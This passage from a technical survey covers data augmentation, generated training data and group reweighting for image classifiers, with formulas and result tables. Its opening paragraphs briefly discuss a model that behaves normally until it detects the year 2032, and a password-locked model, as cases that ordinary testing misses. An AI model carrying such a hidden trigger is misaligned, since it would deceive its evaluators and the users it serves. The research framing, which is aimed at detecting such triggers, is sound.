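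Schwarzer and Niekum built a case like this with an agent that moves through a grid towards a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15 percent had many. At that rate, a test of 96 layouts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of the layouts with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. Forecasts from the test were usually too low. They then trained the agent to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced the forecast's squared error on new layouts by a factor of 14. Similar training reduced the error by a factor of about 60 for the model with the password. But the training data included the rare kinds of input, and the new tests contained only kinds that had occurred in training.

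Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Earlier tests would contain no queries from that year, but such queries might later be all the model receives. A tester who suspected the problem could write the date into test queries, but the model's ordinary scores would give no reason to try this. Hilton therefore considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than methods that only observe its outputs. Examining the internals might reveal the date-checking mechanism before it changes any answers, although the experiments with rare output words do not test for hidden mechanisms of this kind.

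## Augmentation by transforming and mixing training examples

Developers who suspect that a training sample lacks some kinds of input can collect more data or alter the examples they already have. For photographs, the usual alterations are mirroring, random cropping and changes of colour. A program makes a new altered copy each time the network trains on a picture.

### From points to neighbourhoods

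Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the $n$ training examples and places no direct demand on the network's answers anywhere else. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, describe augmentation using a principle from 2000, vicinal risk minimization. It replaces each training example $i$ with a neighbourhood of plausible examples, described by a probability distribution $\nu_i$. Training then minimizes the average loss over all the neighbourhoods,

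$$R_\nu(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim\nu_i}\Big[\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big)\Big],$$

which a program estimates from random draws. If each $\nu_i$ puts all its probability on the original example, this is ordinary training. For photographs, $\nu_i$ might cover an image's mirror image, slight rotations and small changes of scale, all with the original label. The formula does not determine which changes are safe, so the developer has to know that.

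### When a flip or crop helps

A transformation must leave the example's label correct. A flipped photo of a van still shows a van, but flipping a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign. A network that trains on flipped signs with their original labels learns to confuse the two.

A transformed example can stand in for a missing input only if the transformation changes something that also varies in the domain. For example, a darkened picture of a road sign can replace a missing picture taken at dusk, but an upside-down one doesn't replace any missing input, because road signs are hardly ever upside down.

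In the vehicle example, 20,000 pictures lacked 82 percent of the 100,000 combinations. If the ten camera angles form five mirror pairs, each picture and its mirror image cover two combinations, and the missing share falls to $e^{-0.4}$, or 67 percent. If a program could also show every vehicle in all ten colours, the share would fall to $e^{-4}$, or about 2 percent. These figures assume that an altered picture is as useful for training as a real one. Neither change would supply a lighting condition that the collectors left out, and flipping or cropping pictures of poodles cannot produce a picture of a Dalmatian.

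### Averaging two pictures with mixup

Mixup, the method that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced, changes the label along with the picture. It draws two training examples at random and averages them:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The labels are lists of class probabilities, and $\lambda$ comes from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha=1$, all values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With a small $\alpha$, most mixtures consist almost entirely of one picture.

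Suppose $\lambda=0.7$, the first picture shows a dog, and the second shows a cat. A pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture gets the value 170, and the label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 99 percent and "cat" 1 percent, its loss is $-0.7\ln 0.99-0.3\ln 0.01=1.39$. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the probabilities are 70 and 30 percent. Training therefore pushes the network's answer to change gradually along the line between the two pictures.

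Mixup probably doesn't work by supplying inputs that were missing from training. A mixture could resemble a photograph with a reflection in a window, but most mixtures don't resemble anything a camera would record. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also found that mixing only pictures of the same class did not bring the same gains, although it would also supply new examples of each class.

Mixup also makes memorization harder. When half of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones, an ordinary network fitted nearly all the wrong labels and finished with a test error of 44.6 percent. A network trained with strong mixing fitted few of the wrong labels and finished at 12.7 percent. But it also missed more of the correct labels, with a training error of 5.8 percent on them, compared with 0.3 percent for the ordinary network. If Feldman's theory is right, some of the correctly labeled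 examples it missed may be rare ones worth memorizing.

Some mixtures have the wrong label. For example, if the task is to name the time of day, averaging a night picture and a day picture of the same street may produce a picture that looks like dusk, but mixup labels it half night and half day. Researchers call this *manifold intrusion*, because the mixed picture resembles realistic pictures with a different label.

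Mixing can also shift the best solution. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), the input is either −1 or 1, and a quarter of the examples at −1 and three quarters of those at 1 are labelled "yes". A logistic model can match both frequencies exactly. For an input of 0.5, this model predicts a 63.4 percent probability of "yes", but examples mixed to produce that input have an average label of 62.5 percent. Mixup therefore favours a slightly flatter curve, which no longer matches the frequencies at −1 and 1. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that mixup still minimizes the ordinary training loss under mild conditions, but also constructs a case in which mixup does not.

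### CutMix and AugMix

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, paste a rectangle from one picture into another instead of averaging them:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B.$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that remains from picture $A$. In a 224 × 224 pixel picture with $\lambda=0.6$, the rectangle is about 142 pixels on each side. If the rectangle's contents come from a cat picture, the label is 0.4 cat, even when they show only the wall behind the cat.

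CutMix can make up for a lack of training pictures of partly hidden objects, since the network has to recognize an object from whatever part remains visible. When Yun and colleagues blacked out the centre or the border of test pictures, networks trained with CutMix made far fewer errors than ordinary ones, while mixup helped only slightly. The collages that CutMix produces are mostly outside the domain, because they have sharp edges and unrelated contents.

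AugMix, from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, starts from a single picture and keeps its label:

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of tones.
2. Apply each chain to the original picture and average the three results with random weights.
3. Average the outcome with the original picture, again with a random weight.
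4. Make two such versions and penalize the network if its predictions for them and for the original differ.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+c\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2),$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the three predictions and $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}$ is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

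Slightly rotated or shifted pictures can substitute for pictures from missing camera positions. Blends of several such pictures often have double outlines that put them outside the domain, though averaging them with the original limits how far outside they fall. Colour changes need care because they can make a bird look like another species, as Hendrycks and colleagues show.

### Gains on ordinary test images

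The table gives error rates in percent on ordinary held-out images. The baselines for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 already used random flips and crops.

| Images and network | Baseline | mixup | CutMix | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Yun and colleagues) | 23.7 | 22.6 | 21.4 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 23.9 | – | – | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 (Yun and colleagues) | 16.5 | 15.6 | 14.5 | – |
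| CIFAR-10, average of four networks (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

All three methods lowered the average error, by at most about two percentage points. Yun and colleagues report the lowest error reached at any point during training, which makes their figures somewhat optimistic. On CIFAR-10, the differences between the methods are too small to rank them.

The gain also depends on the length of training and the network. In Zhang, Cisse and colleagues' experiments, mixup lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet error by 0.2 percentage points after 90 passes through the data and by 1.5 points after 200. On recordings of spoken commands, it lowered a larger network's test error from 4.6 to 3.4 percent but raised a smaller network's from 10.3 to 11.3 percent.

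### Gains on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the four CIFAR-10 networks on the 15 types of corruption in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. They excluded from AugMix operations that resemble these corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast.

| Average of four networks, in percent | Baseline | mixup | CutMix | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 29.0 | 23.5 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
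| Calibration error on ordinary images | 5.7 | 13.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Calibration error on corrupted images | 23.0 | 11.4 | 19.6 | 8.5 |

CutMix had the lowest error on ordinary images but did slightly worse than the baseline on corrupted ones. AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted images but barely reduced it on ordinary ones. A developer who compared the methods only on a held-out test set would have missed this difference.

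Most of AugMix's gain came from applying varied operations to the training images. For one network, random chains of these operations alone lowered the error on corrupted images from 26.9 to 17.0 percent. Mixing the chains' outputs lowered it to 13.1 percent, and adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions lowered it to 11.2 percent. Adding mixup as well raised the error to 13.3 percent, which Hendrycks and colleagues tentatively attribute to manifold intrusion.

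### Training on the hardest variant

Networks often learn little from randomly altered examples because these are too easy. Some methods therefore look for the variant on which the current network does worst. On-manifold adversarial training, for example, uses an image generator to find such variants.

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, alternate between training and searching. After some ordinary training, they adjust the pixels of each picture $x_0$ in small steps to maximize

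$$\ell\big(f(x),y_0\big)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\lVert g(x)-g(x_0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ gives the network's internal features and $\gamma$ sets the cost of changing them. They add the new pictures to the training sample with their original labels, train further and repeat. The method assumes that a picture with similar features has the same label, however much its pixels have changed, and nothing forces the result to look realistic.

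Volpi and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested them on other collections. With four rounds of search and $\gamma=1$, accuracy rose from 28.3 to 33.5 percent on house numbers from street photographs, and from 54.8 to 58.4 percent on digits with coloured backgrounds. On USPS, a collection of handwritten digits much like MNIST, it fell from 78.9 to 76.8 percent. They suggest that preparing the networks for inputs very different from MNIST made them less accurate on similar ones.

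They also trained networks to label the regions of rendered street scenes. For a network trained on a highway at night and tested in a city, the method raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 11.7 to 20.5 percent. For one trained on a city in spring and tested on a highway, it lowered the overlap from 15.8 to 13.5 percent. The method helped in most cases, but a developer without pictures of the new conditions could not have known in which cases it would help.

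Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, limit the search to changes that normally preserve the label. Their tool, Sensei, can rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its size, and slightly change its shear, zoom, brightness and contrast. It searches with a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a set of random settings for each training picture.
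2. In each pass through the data, create new settings by changing one number at random or by combining parts of two existing settings.
3. Apply each new setting to the original picture and train on the version with the highest loss.
4. Keep the settings with the highest losses as the starting point for the next pass.

The researchers measured robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly in every altered version they tried.

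| Training | Robust accuracy, three kinds of change | Robust accuracy, six kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| One random variant per picture | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst of ten random variants | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Sensei | 79.9% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement came from random variation, and choosing hard variants added to it. Searching for hard variants throughout training also helped. On CIFAR-10, Sensei reached a robust accuracy of 70.7 percent this way, compared with 43.7 percent for retraining on a fixed set of hard variants. Mixup's robust accuracy was below 2 percent. With Sensei, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose on four of the five datasets but fell from 92.8 to 89.5 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The tests used the same kinds of change as the training, so they do not show whether Sensei helps with other kinds,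 such as snow.

### Changing only what is irrelevant

Wildlife cameras stay in one place, so all of a camera's pictures share a background. A network can learn to associate particular trees with a species, and then fail on pictures from a new camera. Replacing the backgrounds at random would prevent this, but it would also remove useful information about habitat, since an elephant is much more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest.

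Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, propose changing only the features that differ between places and are irrelevant to the label. For the wildlife pictures, they cut out the animal and paste it onto a background from a camera that has also recorded its species. For tissue images from different hospitals, they vary the stain colour. For bird calls, they paste the calls into other recordings from the same region.

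They analyse a linear model with unlimited data from each of $D$ places. Let $p$ be the number of features that depend on the place, and let $E$ be the extra error of a model that ignores all of them. If $D<p$, training without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least

$$E\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right).$$

When the training pictures come from few places, some irrelevant features correlate with useful ones by chance, and more pictures from the same places don't remove the correlation. Generic changes such as flips leave this bound unchanged, and randomizing all the place-dependent features adds $E$ to the error however many places there are. With five useful features, 500 irrelevant ones and 200 places, the bound is 60 percent of $E$. If the variance between places is ten times the variance within a place, then in theory the extra error with targeted augmentation is at most about 6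 percent of $E$.

The table shows results on data from cameras, microphones and hospitals that were absent from training. The scores for animals and birds are macro F1, which penalizes both missed and false identifications and weights every species equally. The tumour score is accuracy.

| Task | No augmentation | Best existing method tested | Backgrounds from anywhere | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
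| Animals in camera pictures | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Birds in recordings | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Tumours in tissue images | – | 75.3 | – | 90.5 |

Restricting the backgrounds to suitable habitats raised the scores by 1.8 and 4.1 points. Mixup and CutMix sometimes did worse than no augmentation, possibly because they also distorted useful features, such as the shapes of cells. Targeted augmentation requires knowing which features are irrelevant, and the animal and bird methods also need the position of the animal or call.

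### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) studied random crops on ImageNet, following earlier reports that strong cropping lowered accuracy on some classes by up to 20 percentage points. The standard setting allows crops as small as 8 percent of the picture. Such a crop from a car picture may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to answer "car" for pictures in the class "wheel".

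Much of the reported harm came from the labels used in testing. Many ImageNet pictures have several reasonable labels, and strong cropping may only change which one the network predicts. For the 50 classes that lost the most, accuracy fell by 5 points under the original labels but by 1 point when any reasonable label counted as correct. This more lenient scoring also cut the number of classes that lost more than 4 points from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11, though such losses hardly show in an average over 1,000 classes.

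Kirichenko and colleagues explain that accuracy on the wheel class falls because of how car pictures are cropped. An earlier attempt to help the affected classes by not augmenting them had failed. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the augmentation of classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly, such as "car", which raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5 percent.

Mixing methods also affect classes unequally, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023). *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats the problem as a game between two players and reports smaller differences in accuracy between classes on five datasets.

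### Augmentation in 2025 and 2026

Random crops still help networks trained from scratch, but the best crop strength depends on how long the network trains. Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet for *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*. After 30 passes through the data, accuracy was 69.7 percent when crops could be as small as 25 percent of the image and 67.1 percent when they could be as small as 2.5 percent. After 300 passes, the smaller minimum did better, with 79.8 percent accuracy compared with 78.9 percent.

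Pretraining on a large collection supplies much of the variety that augmentation imitates, so augmentation should help less in fine-tuning. In 2023, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues found that targeted augmentation added 2.0 points for animals at new cameras when they fine-tuned the pretrained network CLIP, and 6.3 points with their original network. For tumours at new hospitals, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 96.0 to 97.1 percent.

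Results from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. In *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025), artificial variants of drone pictures raised an object detector's score by 3.7 points when it trained from scratch and by 2.0 when it started from a pretrained network. Both detectors also used traditional augmentation. *Raw Data Matters* (2025) reports that altered images still improved prompt tuning, which adapts a pretrained image-and-text model by adjusting its prompts.

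Strong changes to training images can help in pretraining but hurt in fine-tuning. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) describes pretraining with blurring, contrast changes and crops as small as 5 percent of the image. In fine-tuning, the researchers limited brightness changes to 5 percent and sometimes inverted the image, because stronger changes lowered performance. These studies cover different tasks and do not compare mixup, CutMix and AugMix on the same large pretrained model, so they do not show which of the three still helps such a model.

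## Generated, collected and reweighted training data

An image generator trained on billions of web pictures can produce pictures of Dalmatians for a training set that has none, which flipping and cropping existing images can't do. Developers can also give more weight in training to the rare examples they already have, or collect more of them.

### What a generator can add

A generator that has learned only from the classifier's own training sample gets all its facts about the domain from that sample. Let $K$ be a fact such as what Dalmatians look like, $S$ the training sample and $X'$ the generated pictures. The pictures depend on $K$ only through $S$, so the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

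$$I(K;X')\le I(K;S),$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If nothing in the sample reveals what Dalmatians look like, the right-hand side is zero, and no number of generated pictures will reveal it either. The generator might happen to put a leopard's spots on a terrier, but the sample contains no evidence that spotted dogs exist and tiger-striped ones do not.

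*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to generators trained on outside data. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B, about two billion captioned web pictures. It may generate kinds of input that a developer's sample lacks, but its output contains no information about LAION-2B beyond what is in the original pictures.

Generated pictures can still raise accuracy, because the inequality limits how much information the pictures contain, not how well a classifier uses it. A generator has built-in assumptions about images, which it passes on to the classifier through its pictures. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained generators and classifiers on the same samples. They note that their experiments can't separate the effect of these assumptions from that of repeating the training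 data in another form.

Kua and Song measure how far a generator $G$ is from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of labelled pictures. For any classifier $f$,

$$|R_{\mathcal{D}}(f)-R_{G}(f)|\le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal{D},G),$$

where $R$ is the error rate on each distribution. If the generator never produces the kinds missing from the sample, the distance is at least the missing mass. With the 17 percent missing mass of the Zipf example, a classifier could be right about every generated picture and wrong about 17 percent of real inputs.

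### Three conditions for useful generated data

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, worked out when generated pictures can replace real ones. Their goal was adversarial robustness, so they counted an answer as right only if small changes to the pixels could not make it wrong. An ordinary classifier labels the generated pictures, and a second network then trains on these and the real pictures to resist such changes. They prove that a second network of unlimited capacity can do as well as one trained on the true distribution if three conditions hold:

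1. The ordinary classifier labels every realistic picture correctly.
2. The generator never produces a slightly altered realistic picture that fools the ordinary classifier.
3. The generator has some chance of producing pictures from every part of the set of realistic pictures.

Kinds of input missing from training can violate two of these conditions. A generator that produces only poodles and terriers fails the third. Even if it could also produce Dalmatians, the first condition would require the ordinary classifier to recognize them already.

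The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an improvement. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier network without outside data correctly classified 57.1 percent of test images under attack. Adding 100 million pictures from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 raised this to 66.1 percent. A smaller experiment reached 59.8 percent even though the ordinary classifier was only 74 percent accurate. Extremely blurry pictures, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class, also improved the result by almost a percentage point. These gains concern small changes to familiar kinds of image, so they are not evidence that the generator produced new kinds.

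### Generators trained on the sample alone

The table compares ways to double a sample of 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using results from Kua and Song's experiments. The altered copies were made with random crops, flips and other standard transformations. The generated pictures come from a diffusion-type model trained on the same 9,000 pictures, the best of four generators at this sample size. Figures are percent accuracy on ordinary test images.

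| Network | 9,000 real | With 9,000 altered copies | With 9,000 generated | 18,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.2 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT | 69.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Swin-T | 68.6 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

For three of the networks, more real pictures helped most. For ConvNeXt-V2, the least accurate network, generated pictures helped as much as real ones. ResNet-18, the most accurate, gained more from altered copies than from generated pictures. Adding 45,000 generated pictures to the full set of 45,000 training pictures lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.9 to 94.4 percent.

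The largest gains are hard to attribute to the generator. With eight generated pictures for every real one, ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.9 to 66.4 percent, but the network also trained for nine times as many steps. Kua and Song found that training on altered copies of the real pictures for the same number of steps achieves most of the largest gains. On a set of 6,306 skin pictures, the same proportion of generated pictures raised accuracy by as much as 4.5 points or lowered it by as much as 5, depending on the network and generator. Part of the change may be due to class balance, since the generated pictures were divided equally among classes that were very unequal in the real data.

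Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, estimated how many generated pictures are worth a given number of real ones. For a generator trained only on the $n$ pictures of a CIFAR-10 sample, they fitted the formula

$$\frac{n_{\text{generated}}}{n}\approx 0.88^{\,n/5000}\left(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n}-1\right),$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ is the number of additional real pictures that would give the same accuracy. Starting from 5,000 pictures, about 6,700 generated ones match 5,000 more real ones, and about 24,000 match 10,000 more. Each further real picture therefore takes more generated pictures to replace. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures are too similar to one another. On a measure of variety within classes, real pictures from 100 ImageNet classes scored 2.09 and generated ones 1.17.

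### Generators with outside data

Wang and colleagues' formulas for the same 100 classes can be used to compare the two types of generator. Starting from 26,000 real pictures, adding 13,000 more real ones helps as much as adding about 118,000 from a generator trained on the original 26,000, or about 17,600 from Stable Diffusion 3, which learned from outside data. The formulas are rough fits, but the difference is large.

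Outside data helps only if it covers the task. When Wang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3 for microscope pictures of particular blood cells, the results looked little like the real cells. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports that a generator trained on a separate set of CIFAR-10 pictures improved a classifier when the generator's distribution was close to the real one. The generator also reproduced some classes better than others, which affected the classifier's accuracy on each class.

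Geng and colleagues tested whether a generator is more useful than the pictures it learned from. They fine-tuned CLIP either on pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1.5 or on pictures of the same classes retrieved from LAION-2B. In both cases, they then trained a final layer on the task's own examples. Accuracy at identifying aircraft models was 64.9 percent without the extra pictures, 68.7 percent with 139,000 generated ones and 82.7 percent with 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match about 15,000 retrieved ones, and adding generated pictures to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. Many of the generated aircraft had the wrong engines or wheels, which help distinguish one model from another.

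Newer generators have not solved this problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 100,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy was 73.0 percent after training on real pictures and lower after training on generated ones. When the prompts contained only class names, pictures from newer generators tended to give lower accuracy than pictures from older ones, although newer generators follow instructions better and produce more attractive pictures. The newer generators' pictures covered less of the variety in real photographs. Detailed captions helped, but they were descriptions of the real training pictures.

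Rare medical pictures are a harder test of generated data. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) started with 362 pictures of simulated injuries and used several generators to expand each training class to 2,000. No generator consistently beat AugMix. Compared with AugMix, one generator raised the detection of head injuries by 32.6 percentage points but lowered the detection of leg injuries by 4.2, though the test sets were small. Networks trained on real pictures with AugMix also recognized hand-picked generated injuries more easily than real ones. The generated pictures tended to show clean, typical cases, which do little to help a network recognize difficult ones.

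Synthetic training images can work better than real ones when their makers know which variation the real ones lack. *SynGallery* (2026) used catalogue photographs of paintings to render the paintings as they would look from different positions in a gallery, which added the viewing angles missing from the photographs. Training on 12,403 renderings gave a painting recognition score of 73.5, compared with 67.2 for the same number of catalogue photographs.

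### Giving rare groups more weight

A developer who has some examples of a rare group can give them more weight in training. Waterbirds, a standard test for such methods, contains pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show land birds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. A network can therefore classify most training pictures correctly from the background alone.

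If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, its average loss for a network with weights $\theta$ is

$$L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Ordinary training minimizes the sum of these losses in proportion to group size, so the 56 waterbirds on land contribute 1.2 percent. Giving the four groups equal weight makes each of these pictures count about 62 times as much as a picture of a land bird on land. Worst-group training minimizes the highest of the group losses:

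$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

*Distributionally robust neural networks for group shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced group DRO, a method for training deep networks this way. During training, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If one group's loss is higher than another's by 1 and $\eta=0.01$, its relative weight grows by about 1 percent per step.

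Reweighting doesn't help a group with no training examples, such as the excluded night pictures of road signs, because the group has no losses to weight. *DDB* (2025) points out that even a group in the sample can have too few examples for reweighting to work well.

### Why weights lose force after a perfect fit

If a network fits every training example perfectly, the loss for each group is zero, and so is any weighted sum of those losses. The training loss therefore doesn't favor one perfect fit over another.

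A small linear model shows the consequence. It describes each picture by three numbers: the bird's shape, the background, and a detail unique to one training picture. A positive score means "land bird". The sample contains a common picture, $(1,2,0)$, and a rare one, $(1,-2,4)$. Both show land birds, and the correct score for both is 1. Gradient training with squared error, starting from zero, ends at the weights

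$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right),$$

which give both pictures a score of exactly 1. A new picture of the rare kind, $(1,-2,0)$, lacks the unique detail and gets a score of $-\tfrac13$, which means "waterbird".

Counting the rare picture a thousand times as much leads to the same result. Every training step still adds multiples of the two training inputs, and only one combination of them fits both pictures, so reweighting changes only the path training takes to reach it. The solution $(1,0,0)$ also fits both pictures and classifies the new one correctly, but reweighting does not lead to it.

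Deep networks behave similarly but not identically. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found that example weights strongly affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs a stronger weight penalty than usual, or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Feldman's case for memorization concerns kinds with a single example, whereas the 56 waterbirds share a pattern that a network can learn, so memorizing each one is a poor substitute for learning that pattern.

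### Results on rare groups

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, compare these methods on three datasets. The CelebA task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, and the training pictures show cats on sofas and beds but dogs with benches and bikes.

SAGE needs no group labels. It sorts the training pictures into clusters and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to generate more pictures like those in the small clusters. It trains the network on the enlarged set, then retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated pictures. Another method in the table does this last step with real pictures from a labelled validation set. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst group and on average.

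| Method | Waterbirds, worst / average | CelebA, worst / average | MetaShift, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.2 / 90.8 | 44.6 / 95.5 | 64.2 / 77.4 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | – |
| Last layer retrained on balanced real pictures | 92.9 / 93.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 72.8 / 77.5 |
| SAGE | 89.5 / 93.5 | 85.7 / 90.1 | 79.1 / 82.3 |

All three methods greatly improve performance on the worst group. Many of the figures come from different papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

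Most of SAGE's gain on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from retraining the last layer. Adding its generated pictures to the training sample raised worst-group accuracy only from 73.2 to 77.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 44.6 to 49.8 percent on CelebA. Adding the same number of pictures generated from the class name alone slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on both. When the main training used no generated pictures, retraining the last layer on a balanced set of a few hundred of them raised worst-group accuracy to as much as 88.6 percent on Waterbirds and 82.6 percent on CelebA. The networks had evidently already learned useful features of the rare groups but gave them too little weight in the final decision.

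Generating more pictures does not necessarily help. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.2 percent with 10,000 generated pictures and 88.3 percent with 20,000. *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (2026) reports a gain of 2.5 percentage points over an earlier method of generating pictures on bird species with very unequal numbers of pictures, but only 0.4 points for the worst group on Waterbirds.

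### Collecting examples where the network is weak

Real examples of a missing kind of input supply information that the training set lacks, but collecting them at random is slow. If waterbirds on land were as rare as they are in the Waterbirds training set, finding 1,000 more would take about 86,000 random pictures. A targeted search needs far fewer pictures but can still be slow. In the injury study, about four hours of preparation and photography usually yielded 8 to 16 usable pictures. By comparison, the generators that the researchers ran themselves each made at least 2,000 pictures per class in under 48 hours on a single processor.

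A targeted repair has four steps:

1. Choose a kind of input on which the network often errs, or of which the sample has few examples.
2. Collect new examples and set some aside for testing. The training and test examples should come from different people, animals or cameras.
3. Retrain the network on the old and new examples together.
4. Test it on the examples set aside, on related kinds and on the original test set.

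Searching for a network's errors to decide which kind of input to focus on can waste effort, because the search may turn up wrong labels or a misleading group, as Domino sometimes did. Choosing a kind because it has few examples can also waste effort, since the network may already find it easy, as it did most unseen dog breeds in Su and colleagues' tests.

Separating the sources in the second step matters because near-duplicates on both sides of the split can make a repair look more effective than it is. The injury pictures showed 211 people, some from as many as four angles, and the researchers kept all pictures of each person on the same side.

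### Whether repairs spread

A repair is useful only if it also works on new inputs of the same kind. Geng and colleagues removed copies of test pictures from the pictures they retrieved, and training on the retrieved pictures raised accuracy on other aircraft photographs. Including night pictures in the training data of Hashemi and colleagues' wildlife network also greatly raised its score on other night pictures.

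Adding isolated examples can have a much narrower effect. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, removing the rare training images with high influence mainly lowered accuracy on the test images they were paired with, so adding one such image should mainly improve accuracy on inputs close to it. After Madan and colleagues added 20,000 failures to the training data, a new search still found errors.

Results on MetaShift offer some evidence that retraining on generated pictures can help with a kind of input missing from training. The test pictures include a shelf background that occurs in no training picture. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a generator without any shelf pictures, then retrained only the last layer of the network on 132 generated pictures. In one comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2 to 73.4 percent. A likely reason is that the network came to rely less on backgrounds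 in general. But the effect is uncertain, because smaller generated sets gave 62.6 and 68.5 percent. Shelves were also probably in the pretraining data of both the generator and the network.

These methods can also cause new errors. On CelebA, group DRO doubled the worst group's accuracy, but average accuracy fell from 95.5 to 93.9 percent. The test set has 19,962 pictures, of which 180 show blond men. If blond men were the worst group under ordinary training, the network trained with group DRO made at least 80 fewer errors on them and about 400 more on the other pictures. The wildlife network trained on day and night pictures also scored slightly lower on the original test set than the one trained on day pictures alone. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

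### Larger and more diverse data

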